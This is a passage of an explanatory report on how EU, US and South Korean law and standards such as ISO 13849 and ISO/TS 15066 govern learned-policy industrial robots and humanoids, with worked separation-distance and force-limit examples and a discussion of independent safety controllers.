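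Both records exist only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. Section 1.2.1 gives an injured worker no right to see them. The one-year record covers only safety systems. For example, it must include data on a camera-based safety system's decision that nobody is near the arm. The section does not require anyone to keep the camera image or the movement command when the learned policy pulls at the fragment.

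A separate requirement, section 1.1.9, helps to show which software was running. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or the result of tampering.

### What the supervisor must see and may do

Section 1.1.6 of the Machinery Regulation, on fatigue and stress, requires manufacturers to take into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A control room where an operator must watch twelve video feeds for a rare slip would be hard to reconcile with this. Another principle is avoiding a work rate set by the machine, which was part of the problem in Amazon's robotic warehouses. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in terms an operator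 can understand. A programmed arm can easily display its next step, and a robot running a learned policy can display its planned path, but any explanation it generates may not give the real cause of the movement.

Section 1.1.6 places duties on the designer. It does not regulate the employer's decision about how many screens one person watches and for how long.

The rules for mobile machines are more specific. The 2006 directive was written on the assumption that each machine had a driver, on board, alongside or at a remote control, according to the draft legislation reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022). The new Regulation covers "autonomous mobile machinery", which carries out its essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. This should include driverless warehouse vehicles and many walking robots, but not an arm bolted to the floor. These machines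 must work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

Section 3.2.4 requires, where relevant, a supervisory function, meaning a remote link between the machine and its supervisor. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is not active.

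The supervisor may only command the robot to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. Someone who steers the robot around a dropped box so that it can continue its delivery is driving it by remote control, and different rules apply. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected confirmation signal does not arrive.

The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "non permanent surveillance", so the link must be working but the supervisor can look away. No provision limits the number of machines per supervisor. Good alerts are essential under these rules, since a supervisor who isn't always watching depends on them.

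The supervisory function must allow commands only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and another rule requires the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. A sensible design would stop the machine automatically when the view is lost.

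### When a safety system needs an outside assessor

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists exceptions, including safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure a safety function. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in assessing these. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, describes the notified body's involvement as obligatory in draft minutes from April. The notified body may examine a sample of the product, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or verify a single unit, which would suit a one-off foundry installation.

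If a learned policy moves the arm at the casting machine while a conventional switch on the gate stops it, the arm needs no outside assessment on this ground. An execution monitor that checks the weight of each casting doesn't need one either, as long as nobody relies on it to protect people. But if the integrator replaces the fence with a camera model that recognises people and stops the arm, that model performs a safety function, and a notified body would have to assess it, assuming it counts as self-evolving.

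Even when outside assessment is required, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advises that it covers only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine. If the camera model that detects people is a separate product that has already passed, the machine doesn't need outside certification just because it contains that model. The strictest check therefore applies to the AI that protects people from the robot, while the AI that moves the robot can reach the market on its manufacturer's own assessment. This makes sense if the protective system works independently of the AI that moves the robot. It is less reassuring for dropped loads and wrecked moulds, which a person detector will not prevent.

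Conventional presence detectors, such as light curtains, come under Part B of the annex. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they fully follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has recognised for this purpose. Otherwise, they also need a notified body.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear how many learned models the Part A rule covers. Most models learn during training and then run with their parameters fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the rule covers these models too, because their behaviour was learned and is hard to predict. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this reading. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports excluding these models, since they do not change while they work.

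The recitals, which are the European Union's explanation of the rule, support Intertek's reading somewhat more than its critics'. According to them, learning systems need outside assessment because of features such as data dependency and opacity, and frozen models share these features. The exemption is for software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model arguably meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody programmed its responses. A manufacturer that wrongly assumes its frozen safety models are exempt risks selling an unlawful product, which is usually worse than paying for an unnecessary assessment.

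The same words determine whether a frozen learned policy must stay within its defined task and movement space under section 1.2.1, and whether its machine must keep the one-year record. On the narrow reading, only the general rules on control systems would apply to most VLAs, although the stricter rules seem to suit them best. The Commission is writing a guide that may help, but it will not be legally binding. The guide's chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software vendor's progress page.

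### How machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally added a second set of duties to these. Under its Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a listed kind of product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. Machinery was in Section A of the list, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, where hardly any of those requirements apply directly.

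The AI that stops the arm can still be classified as high-risk, but the classification now has different consequences. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the only provisions that still apply unconditionally are Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which are mostly amendments to other laws and final provisions. Three articles on supervised test schemes apply only once the product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

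The Commission must bring those requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. Parliament or the Council can block them. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect these parts of the AI Act:

- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
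- Article 17, on the provider's quality management system
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after its sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The amended AI Act's own requirements for AI in products start on that same date, so the move opens no gap before then. Until the EU recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may show compliance by using those it recognises under the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under both laws. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The word "reflect" leaves the Commission some room, and the new requirements will cover only high-risk systems, which will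 usually exclude a learned policy with no safety function.

### The employer's duties in the EU

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must keep logs under their control for at least six months, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

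Article 26 of the AI Act is not among the provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. It is also not on the list that the delegated acts must reflect, and it would fit badly there because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design and build machines. That regulation leaves protection during use to the member states. An employer may still have Article 26 duties for other software on the same site. For instance, a fleet program that assigns tasks to human workers according to their individual behaviour may be high-risk under the AI Act's separate rules on employment.

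The employer's duties for the robot itself come from workplace-safety law, mainly two directives that member states have turned into national law. The Framework Directive of 1989 makes the employer responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. The employer must assess risks, train workers when new equipment or technology arrives, and consult them or their representatives when planning its introduction. The employer must also adapt work to the individual, partly to relieve monotony, which is relevant to long shifts in a control room.

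The more specific Work Equipment Directive of 2009 requires employers to choose equipment suited to the job and the site, and to keep it safe throughout its life. If safety depends on how a machine is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use and again after it moves to a new site. Equipment exposed to deterioration needs periodic inspections, plus special inspections after events such as modifications and accidents. Employers must tell workers about foreseeable abnormal situations as well as normal operation. Both directives cover conventional machines and machines that use machine learning, whether or not the model is "self-evolving".

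Together they replace much of Article 26, and they go further by requiring employers to consult workers, not just inform them. They contain no equivalent to the six-month rule on AI logs and don't expressly require an employer to tell the manufacturer when a system behaves dangerously. National law or a purchase contract may fill these gaps, but an employer can't count on either.

### The union's objection and the legislators' reasons

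industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objects to the removal of machinery from what it calls the AI Act's automatic high-risk classification. It fears that some high-impact uses will escape stricter oversight and that workers will end up with a weaker, more fragmented safety framework. It also expects more surveillance, loss of skills and heavier mental load unless there are safeguards, and wants workers involved from the design stage onwards.

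In recital 42 of the amendment, the European Union argues that applying both laws might produce overlaps and that the machinery sector's specific nature justifies one set of rules. Protection must remain consistent with the AI Act, and the deadline for the delegated acts is meant to prevent a gap. The concern about overlaps is hard to reconcile with recital 37 of the same text, which describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". Perhaps the legislators had duplicated paperwork in mind, which is a real cost to small manufacturers even where the laws' requirements differ in substance.

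industriAll Europe somewhat overstates the formal change, because Article 6(1) still applies. On the manufacturer's duties, the legislators have a fair answer if the delegated acts are thorough, and nobody can judge that yet. On the employer's duties the union has the better case. Recital 42 doesn't mention Article 26 and promises nothing in its place, and most of the people whom robots hurt are hurt on an employer's site during use, often during maintenance.

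### The United States

US federal law has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. No agency requires a manufacturer to assess and certify an industrial robot before selling it. OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots. It regulates employers, including integrators and robot makers when their own staff work on a site, and applies general rules to both conventional machines and machines whose behavior is learned. A separate agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, regulates workplace safety in mines, including those that use driverless trucks.

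The broadest rule is the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires each employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm and that a feasible remedy was available. A robot arm that can crush somebody is plainly a recognised hazard. Recognition is harder to prove when a robot's learned policy fails to follow an instruction after a lamp has moved, though published tests of such failures make it more difficult for an employer to claim it didn't know of the hazard.

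Two specific standards matter most. The machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect operators and other employees from moving parts and flying debris, for example with barriers or electronic devices. The lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. It requires the employer to write procedures, train workers and inspect the procedures at least once a year. When contractors service the machine, they and the host employer must tell each other about their lockout procedures.

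The lockout rule has an exception for minor adjustments and servicing that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, provided the employer uses another effective form of protection. Relying on this exception for the ten daily entries to clear a learned policy's mistakes would be risky, because the exception does not allow an employer to send a technician within reach of a live arm.

Voluntary industry standards contain much of the detail on robot safety. In the US, they don't bind employers by themselves, but OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it. This approach adapts to new machines without new legislation, but it often takes effect only after an inspection or an injury. In the EU, following a harmonised standard is also voluntary but creates a legal presumption that the product complies, which gives manufacturers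 more certainty before sale. The EU also has rules on what a supervisor must be able to see and on recording safety decisions, and the US has no general equivalent.

### South Korea

In South Korea, where the deaths at the vegetable-packing plant and the food plant happened, employers must follow the robot-specific rules in Articles 222 to 224 of the Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards.

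For normal operation, the employer must put up a fence at least 1.8 metres high, or lower if the robot's range makes that height unnecessary. Where a conveyor or something similar leaves a gap in the fence, the employer must install a safety mat, light beams or another device that senses people. The labour minister can waive these measures for a robot that meets recognised Korean or international safety standards, which allows robots to share a space with people lawfully.

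When a worker is within a robot's range to teach it movements, the employer must set rules on matters such as the arm's speed, signals between workers and how to respond to anything abnormal. For repair, inspection or cleaning within that range, the employer must stop the robot and prevent others from starting it, for instance by locking the start switch and keeping the key elsewhere. This rule addresses the danger that killed the contractor at the food plant. If the work can only be done with the robot running, the employer must take the same precautions as for teaching. Industrial robots also need a safety inspection within three years of installation and every two years after that.

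These rules are easier to check than a general duty, since an inspector can measure a fence. They fit a fixed arm much better than a humanoid that walks between workstations, and they don't regulate how a learned policy chooses its movements.

### Duties and duty-holders

| Duty | Duty-holder | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks, design the machine safely, declare compliance and attach the CE mark | Manufacturer; integrator for the complete installation; employer that builds for its own use | Machinery Regulation, Articles 3 and 10, Annex III |
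| Reassess a machine after a substantial modification | Whoever makes the modification, including an employer | Machinery Regulation, Article 18 |
| Keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space | Manufacturer | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 |
| Enable the five-year log of interventions and safety software, and the one-year record of safety decisions | Manufacturer | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 |
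| Avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | Manufacturer | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6 |
| Provide the supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines and block operation without it | Manufacturer | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 3.2.4 |
| Obtain outside assessment of self-evolving machine-learning safety systems | Manufacturer | Machinery Regulation, Article 25 and Annex I, Part A |
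| Add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | European Commission | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Article 3 |
| Assess workplace risks, train workers and consult them on new technology | Employer in the EU | Framework Directive 89/391/EEC, through national law |
| Choose suitable equipment, maintain it and have it inspected | Employer in the EU | Work Equipment Directive 2009/104/EC, through national law |
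| Keep the workplace free from recognised serious hazards | Employer in the US | Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 5(a)(1) |
| Guard dangerous machine parts | Employer in the US | 29 CFR 1910.212 |
| Control hazardous energy during servicing | Employer in the US, coordinating with contractors | 29 CFR 1910.147 |
| Fence robots, set teaching rules and prevent restarts during maintenance | Employer in South Korea | Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards, Articles 222–224 |

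## Setting limits and building a separate safety system

The law sets general duties and leaves most of the engineering to the integrator, who builds the robot into its workplace. At the foundry, the integrator has to choose distances, speeds and switches that meet those duties, and the resulting system must be able to stop the arm regardless of what its learned policy commands.

### Operating limits

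A robot's operating limits are the tasks, space, speeds, loads and conditions that somebody has assessed it for. The casting arm's limits might allow it to unload two named castings from one machine, dip them in the tank and place them in the press. It would have to stay inside its fence, move no faster than 1 metre per second, carry no more than 3 kilograms and run only while a fan keeps steam off the camera.

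A conventional program needs a similar list of conditions, but the conditions are much harder to write down for a learned policy. In Fei and colleagues' simulations, a modest change in camera position made good policies fail most of the time. The integrator should therefore record the camera position, lighting and castings used in testing, and treat anything else as outside the limits until someone tests it.

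Limits on position, speed and load are easy to enforce automatically because ordinary sensors measure all three. Restricting the robot to scenes that resemble its training data depends instead on staff and execution monitors, because no ordinary sensor measures that resemblance. Both are much less dependable than a position sensor.

### Assessing each hazard

The integrator next lists everything people will do near the robot, including cleaning, clearing jams and repairs, and works out how each activity could injure them. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists crushing, flying objects, repetitive strain and too much trust in the machine among the hazards. Where people share the robot's space, the assessment should also cover how often and for how long they are there, and whether several come at once. EU-OSHA warns that people and robots get in each other's way most when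 both reach for the same object. For example, a worker might pick up a dropped casting while the arm returns for it.

If a control system has to prevent the injury, the integrator must also decide how reliable that system needs to be. Under ISO 13849-1, the main standard on this, the required reliability depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed often, and whether they could get out of the way. At the casting machine, a crushed chest is irreversible, and technicians can't count on dodging the arm at close range. Ten short entries a day count as infrequent, because the usual threshold is about one every 15 minutes. These conditions require "performance level d", the second highest of five levels. If the policy dropped so many castings that technicians went in every ten minutes, the gate would need the highest level, e.

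### Fences, detection and contact

A fence is the obvious protection when a robot handles castings at several hundred degrees. It still works when the cameras are fogged, and a strong one also stops a casting that slips out of the gripper at speed. But it takes up floor space and rules out jobs that a person and a robot do together.

EU-OSHA describes four alternatives. With a monitored standstill, the robot stops when somebody enters. Its power stays on, and the control system checks that it doesn't move. With hand guiding, the robot moves only while a person steers it using a control on its arm. Speed and separation monitoring lets the person and the robot move freely but stops the robot if they get too close. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure the person.

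ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, covers these methods. Its 2025 edition incorporated the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. About 10% of industrial workers in a 2024 European survey said their workplace used such robots, though most of the robots work beside people without sharing a task.

Limiting the robot's force would not protect workers from a hot casting, which burns at any force. Force limiting is also generally a poor fit for learned policies. EU-OSHA wants robots to move logically and predictably so that workers can avoid contact, and a robot does not move that way if its learned policy suddenly sends it back for a fragment.

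### How far away the robot must stop

Suppose the integrator replaces part of the fence with a sensor that detects people. The robot must begin to stop while the person is still far enough away, because the person keeps walking and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. For constant speeds, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 is:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S is the minimum separation distance. If the person is closer than this, the robot must already be stopping.
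- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. The usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within range until the brakes receive the command to stop.
- T_s is the stopping time, from that command until the robot is still.
- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
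- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far part of a body, such as an outstretched arm, can reach past the edge of the detection area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's position.

The example robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.30 metres. The last column shows the same robot with a learned person detector that needs an extra 0.2 seconds to process each image.

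| Part of the distance | Fast sensor | Slow learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Minimum separation** | **1.19 m** | **1.71 m** |

The slower detector adds 0.52 metres to the required distance in every direction from which somebody can approach. The integrator could remove nearly all of this increase by halving the robot's speed, but this would lengthen the work cycle. If the robot brakes equally hard, its stopping time also halves, and the distance with the slower detector falls to 1.21 metres.

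Real distances are often larger. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs, and an arm can reach well ahead of them. For this case, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such sensors, sets C at 0.85 metres or more, nearly three times the whole allowance in the example. The formula also allows for a delay in detecting the person, but not for the sensor missing them altogether.

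### Force limits by body region

Where contact is acceptable, ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard the robot may press on each part of the body. The limits are twice as high for a brief knock that leaves the person free to move back as for contact that traps them against a wall or table. The specification does not allow brief knocks to the head.

| Body region | Trapped | Brief knock |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | Not allowed |
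| Face | 65 N | Not allowed |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. Pressure has separate limits, because the same force hurts far more through a narrow edge than through a padded surface. Researchers in Mainz provided the data for the pressure limits by pressing a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. These limits are therefore closer to the onset of pain than to serious injury, which leaves some margin, but they give an integrator little information about older or injured workers.

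The specification also converts force into speed by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region and the two masses are those that take part in the collision. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre. For an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load, m_robot is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, or 13 kilograms. With F at 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 0.57 metres per second. This is only a starting point, and the integrator still has to measure the force on the finished installation with its real gripper and load.

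### A controller that the policy cannot overrule

The safety controller works independently of the learned policy that commands the motors. It is usually a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a small dedicated industrial computer with its own inputs from the gate switch, the laser scanner and the joint position sensors. If the gate opens or the arm crosses a speed or position limit, the controller stops the motors, and no command from the policy can prevent it.

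Engineers can test the separate safety system without understanding the model's billions of parameters. They open the gate and measure how long the arm takes to stop. The test is still valid after someone retrains the model, as long as the arm's mass, speed and load stay within the limits.

The two systems also need separate equipment. If the policy and the person detector share a camera, a fogged lens can cause a bad movement and also stop the detector from seeing the person in danger. In Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe*, Jenny Shern of the robot-controller maker NexCOBOT likewise describes functional safety that runs independently of the AI and intervenes when conditions become unsafe. Her company sells hardware for this, but the engineering argument for separation is sound and doesn't depend on her view.

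### Performance levels

A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For the gate, a dangerous failure means that somebody could open it and the arm would keep moving. ISO 13849-1 defines the levels by the average number of dangerous failures per hour. The last column shows this as years of continuous operation per failure.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years per failure |
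|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for most safety functions by default, while the 2025 edition sets the levels function by function in an annex. The failure rates are averages across many machines, so they don't imply that a single gate switch will last a thousand years. Designers achieve these rates mainly by duplicating parts. A level d gate typically has two contacts, either of which can stop the arm, and a controller that compares them. If one contact sticks, the other still works, and the controller detects the fault from the mismatch.

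The level applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the motors, and the failure rates of its parts add up. If a level d controller depends on an unreliable person detector, the safety function as a whole is still unreliable.

Designers calculate the failure rate from the expected life of switches, relays and chips, and from the share of faults the system detects itself. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead requires a disciplined process of written specifications, reviews and tests. A learned model fits neither approach. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera, or check the model's parameters against such a specification.

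Measuring the failure rate directly is possible in principle but takes a great deal of data. Suppose a detector picks up 99.99% of the people who approach, and ten people approach every hour. It would miss one person every thousand hours, which is a thousand times the upper limit for performance level d. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, engineers would need about 3 million hours of representative operation without one dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take more than three years to accumulate those hours, and a substantial change to the model could mean starting again. Integrators therefore rarely seek a performance level for a learned policy, and instead remove the need for one by assigning the safety function to a simpler system.

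### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Cutting power to the casting arm is usually safe because brakes hold its joints. A standing humanoid, however, needs its motors to correct its balance many times a second to keep its centre of mass above its feet. Without power, its knees fold or it topples. A rigid body with its mass 0.9 metres above the ground tips at a rate that doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so there is little time for the robot to recover or for anyone nearby to step back.

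A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest and then cuts the power. Before that happens, a humanoid has to reach a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting. This depends on working motors and balance software, so the safety system relies on some of the parts whose failure it is supposed to guard against.

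Agility Robotics' article *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever it lost communication with the controller, which created a new hazard. Later versions have an onboard safety PLC and use a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this PLC provides safety functions at performance level d. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept all of its deployed humanoids behind barriers.

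### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It would apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part would cover integrating these robots into a workplace, and a separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots.

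The draft is meant to set safety requirements for all significant hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, explains that the group wants to define the required safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This avoids tying a young technology to particular designs, but it leaves much of the hard work to manufacturers, who would still have to show that a robot sitting down near a person is safe enough.

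The draft standard doesn't cover the hazards of nuclear sites, underground work or loads such as molten metal and acids. A humanoid could still lawfully do such work, but its integrator would have to assess those hazards without guidance from the standard.

Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, which would put publication around mid-2028. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft open for consultation, with wider votes still to come. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that no publication date had been announced, and Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) described humanoid safety standards as still in development in December. Even if the work stays on schedule, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply for well over a year before manufacturers have this standard to follow.

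China is moving faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That may still be too fast for a heavy robot. For a 129-kilogram humanoid walking into somebody's chest, the collision formula above gives a limit of only about 0.3 metres per second, although this is a rough estimate because the formula was designed for robot arms.

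Most of the other figures that 北京日报 lists concern performance. For example, robots should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. At the casting machine's pace of 960 cycles a day, a robot that only just met this target would fail 96 times.

Mandatory rules on physical safety are at an earlier stage. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine compulsory standards for humanoid robots, including mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is consulting on whether to start these projects, so the requirements have not yet been written.

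### How Digit 5 reacts to a person

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, its fifth-generation humanoid, which it designed to work near people without barriers, partly for commercial reasons. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

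Digit 5 uses cameras and AI software to detect people. Depending on where a person is, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. It also warns people with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops down when somebody comes round a corner. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall.

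This matters more for Digit 5 than for a light robot. It is about 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A 0.9-metre drop in its centre of mass would release about 1,100 joules, nearly twice as much as for the 70-kilogram robot considered earlier. Its height also exceeds both separation distances in the worked example, so a falling Digit could hit someone standing at a distance correctly calculated for a robot arm. The integrator has to add the space the robot could fall into.

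Sitting down also takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot was stable. At a blind corner, the robot's own cameras may not detect the person that early. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on sensing from outside the robot, which could help at blind corners, and on a pendant that lets a person stop the robot.

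An independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a network connection. It is separate from the software that plans the work, but it still depends on the AI to detect people. The claim that Digit 5 can work safely beside people is premature. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news still described this as a development goal, with early customers due to receive the robot in the first half of 2027. Agility's 65,000 hours of operation don't show that it can either, because the company's earlier robots worked behind barriers. Even if the new detector had run for all those hours without a dangerous failure, that would be only about 2% of the hours needed to demonstrate level d statistically.

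### Should AI be part of the safety function?

The main argument for using AI is that conventional sensors miss things too. A model that processed the whole scene might have detected the man under the forklift at the water-bottling company, who was outside the area its sensor covered. Conventional scanners also can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so they stop the machine for both, and supervisors who lose production to needless stops may be tempted to switch the protection off. The argument is stronger for a walking robot, because a fence can't follow it and its swaying makes a simple scanner's view unsteady.

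Agility Robotics sets two conditions for AI in this role. Developers should measure how well the model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and they should keep monitoring it after deployment in case it encounters conditions they did not anticipate. Both are sensible, but monitoring mostly reveals a weakness after it has affected the robot's behavior, possibly while a person was in front of the robot.

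The argument against relying on a learned detector for safety is that good average performance does not guarantee good performance in the worst case. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case". A learned detector may find almost everybody and still miss a crouching worker in dark overalls every time, whereas random hardware faults are spread evenly. Duplication works well for gate switches but helps much less with detectors if both copies learned from the same pictures.

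Engineers can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by letting the AI make the robot more cautious but never less. The casting arm could slow down when a camera model detects somebody near the fence, while the gate switch would still stop it regardless of what the model detects. If the model misses the person, the arm is as safe as it would be without the model. This only works while the conventional protection stays in place. If the integrator removes the fence because the model detects people well, their safety depends on the model.

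The general standards on functional safety, meaning protection that depends on a control system working correctly, offer little help with such a model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, from which many of the others derive, predates modern machine learning and recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in more detail and separates it into three groups, which are AI that performs a safety function, AI that only affects how often the safety function has to act, and AI that is fully isolated from the safety function. Digit 5's person detector belongs in the first group. The casting arm's policy belongs in the second, because people come to the gate more often when the policy performs badly.

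The report also distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can handle from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, and Agility was still contributing to the follow-up shortly before unveiling Digit 5. Until assessors have such requirements, a manufacturer can make a case for a particular detector but has to persuade them that both the method and the result are adequate.

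For a fixed arm like the one at the foundry, keeping AI out of the safety function is the better choice, because a fence and a switch are enough. For a humanoid in a shared aisle, keeping AI out probably means keeping the barriers for now. A buyer who wants to remove them should ask for two figures. The first is the detector's miss rate, in the buyer's own lighting, for people who are crouching, partly hidden or carrying boxes. The second is the longest time the robot takes to reach a stable posture with a full load.

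## Detecting a failing task while the robot works

The foundry's gate switch protects a technician who walks in, but detecting that half a casting has stayed in the mould requires an execution monitor. None of the monitors described here is a certified safety function, so people near the robot still depend on the gate switch.

Engineers can write the checks for a conventional robot arm by hand, because its program fixes what should happen at each step. With a learned policy, they can still check the result by weighing the finished casting, but fixed rules about the movements don't work, because an unusual movement may be a sensible recovery. Researchers have therefore trained models to judge how a run is going. Nearly all the experiments below concern robots with learned policies.

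At short intervals, each of these monitors takes in measurements and computes a failure score, which should be higher when the run is going wrong. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot pauses, tries again or waits for a supervisor.

Researchers often evaluate a failure score before choosing a threshold. The usual measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 100%.

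### Disagreement between successive plans

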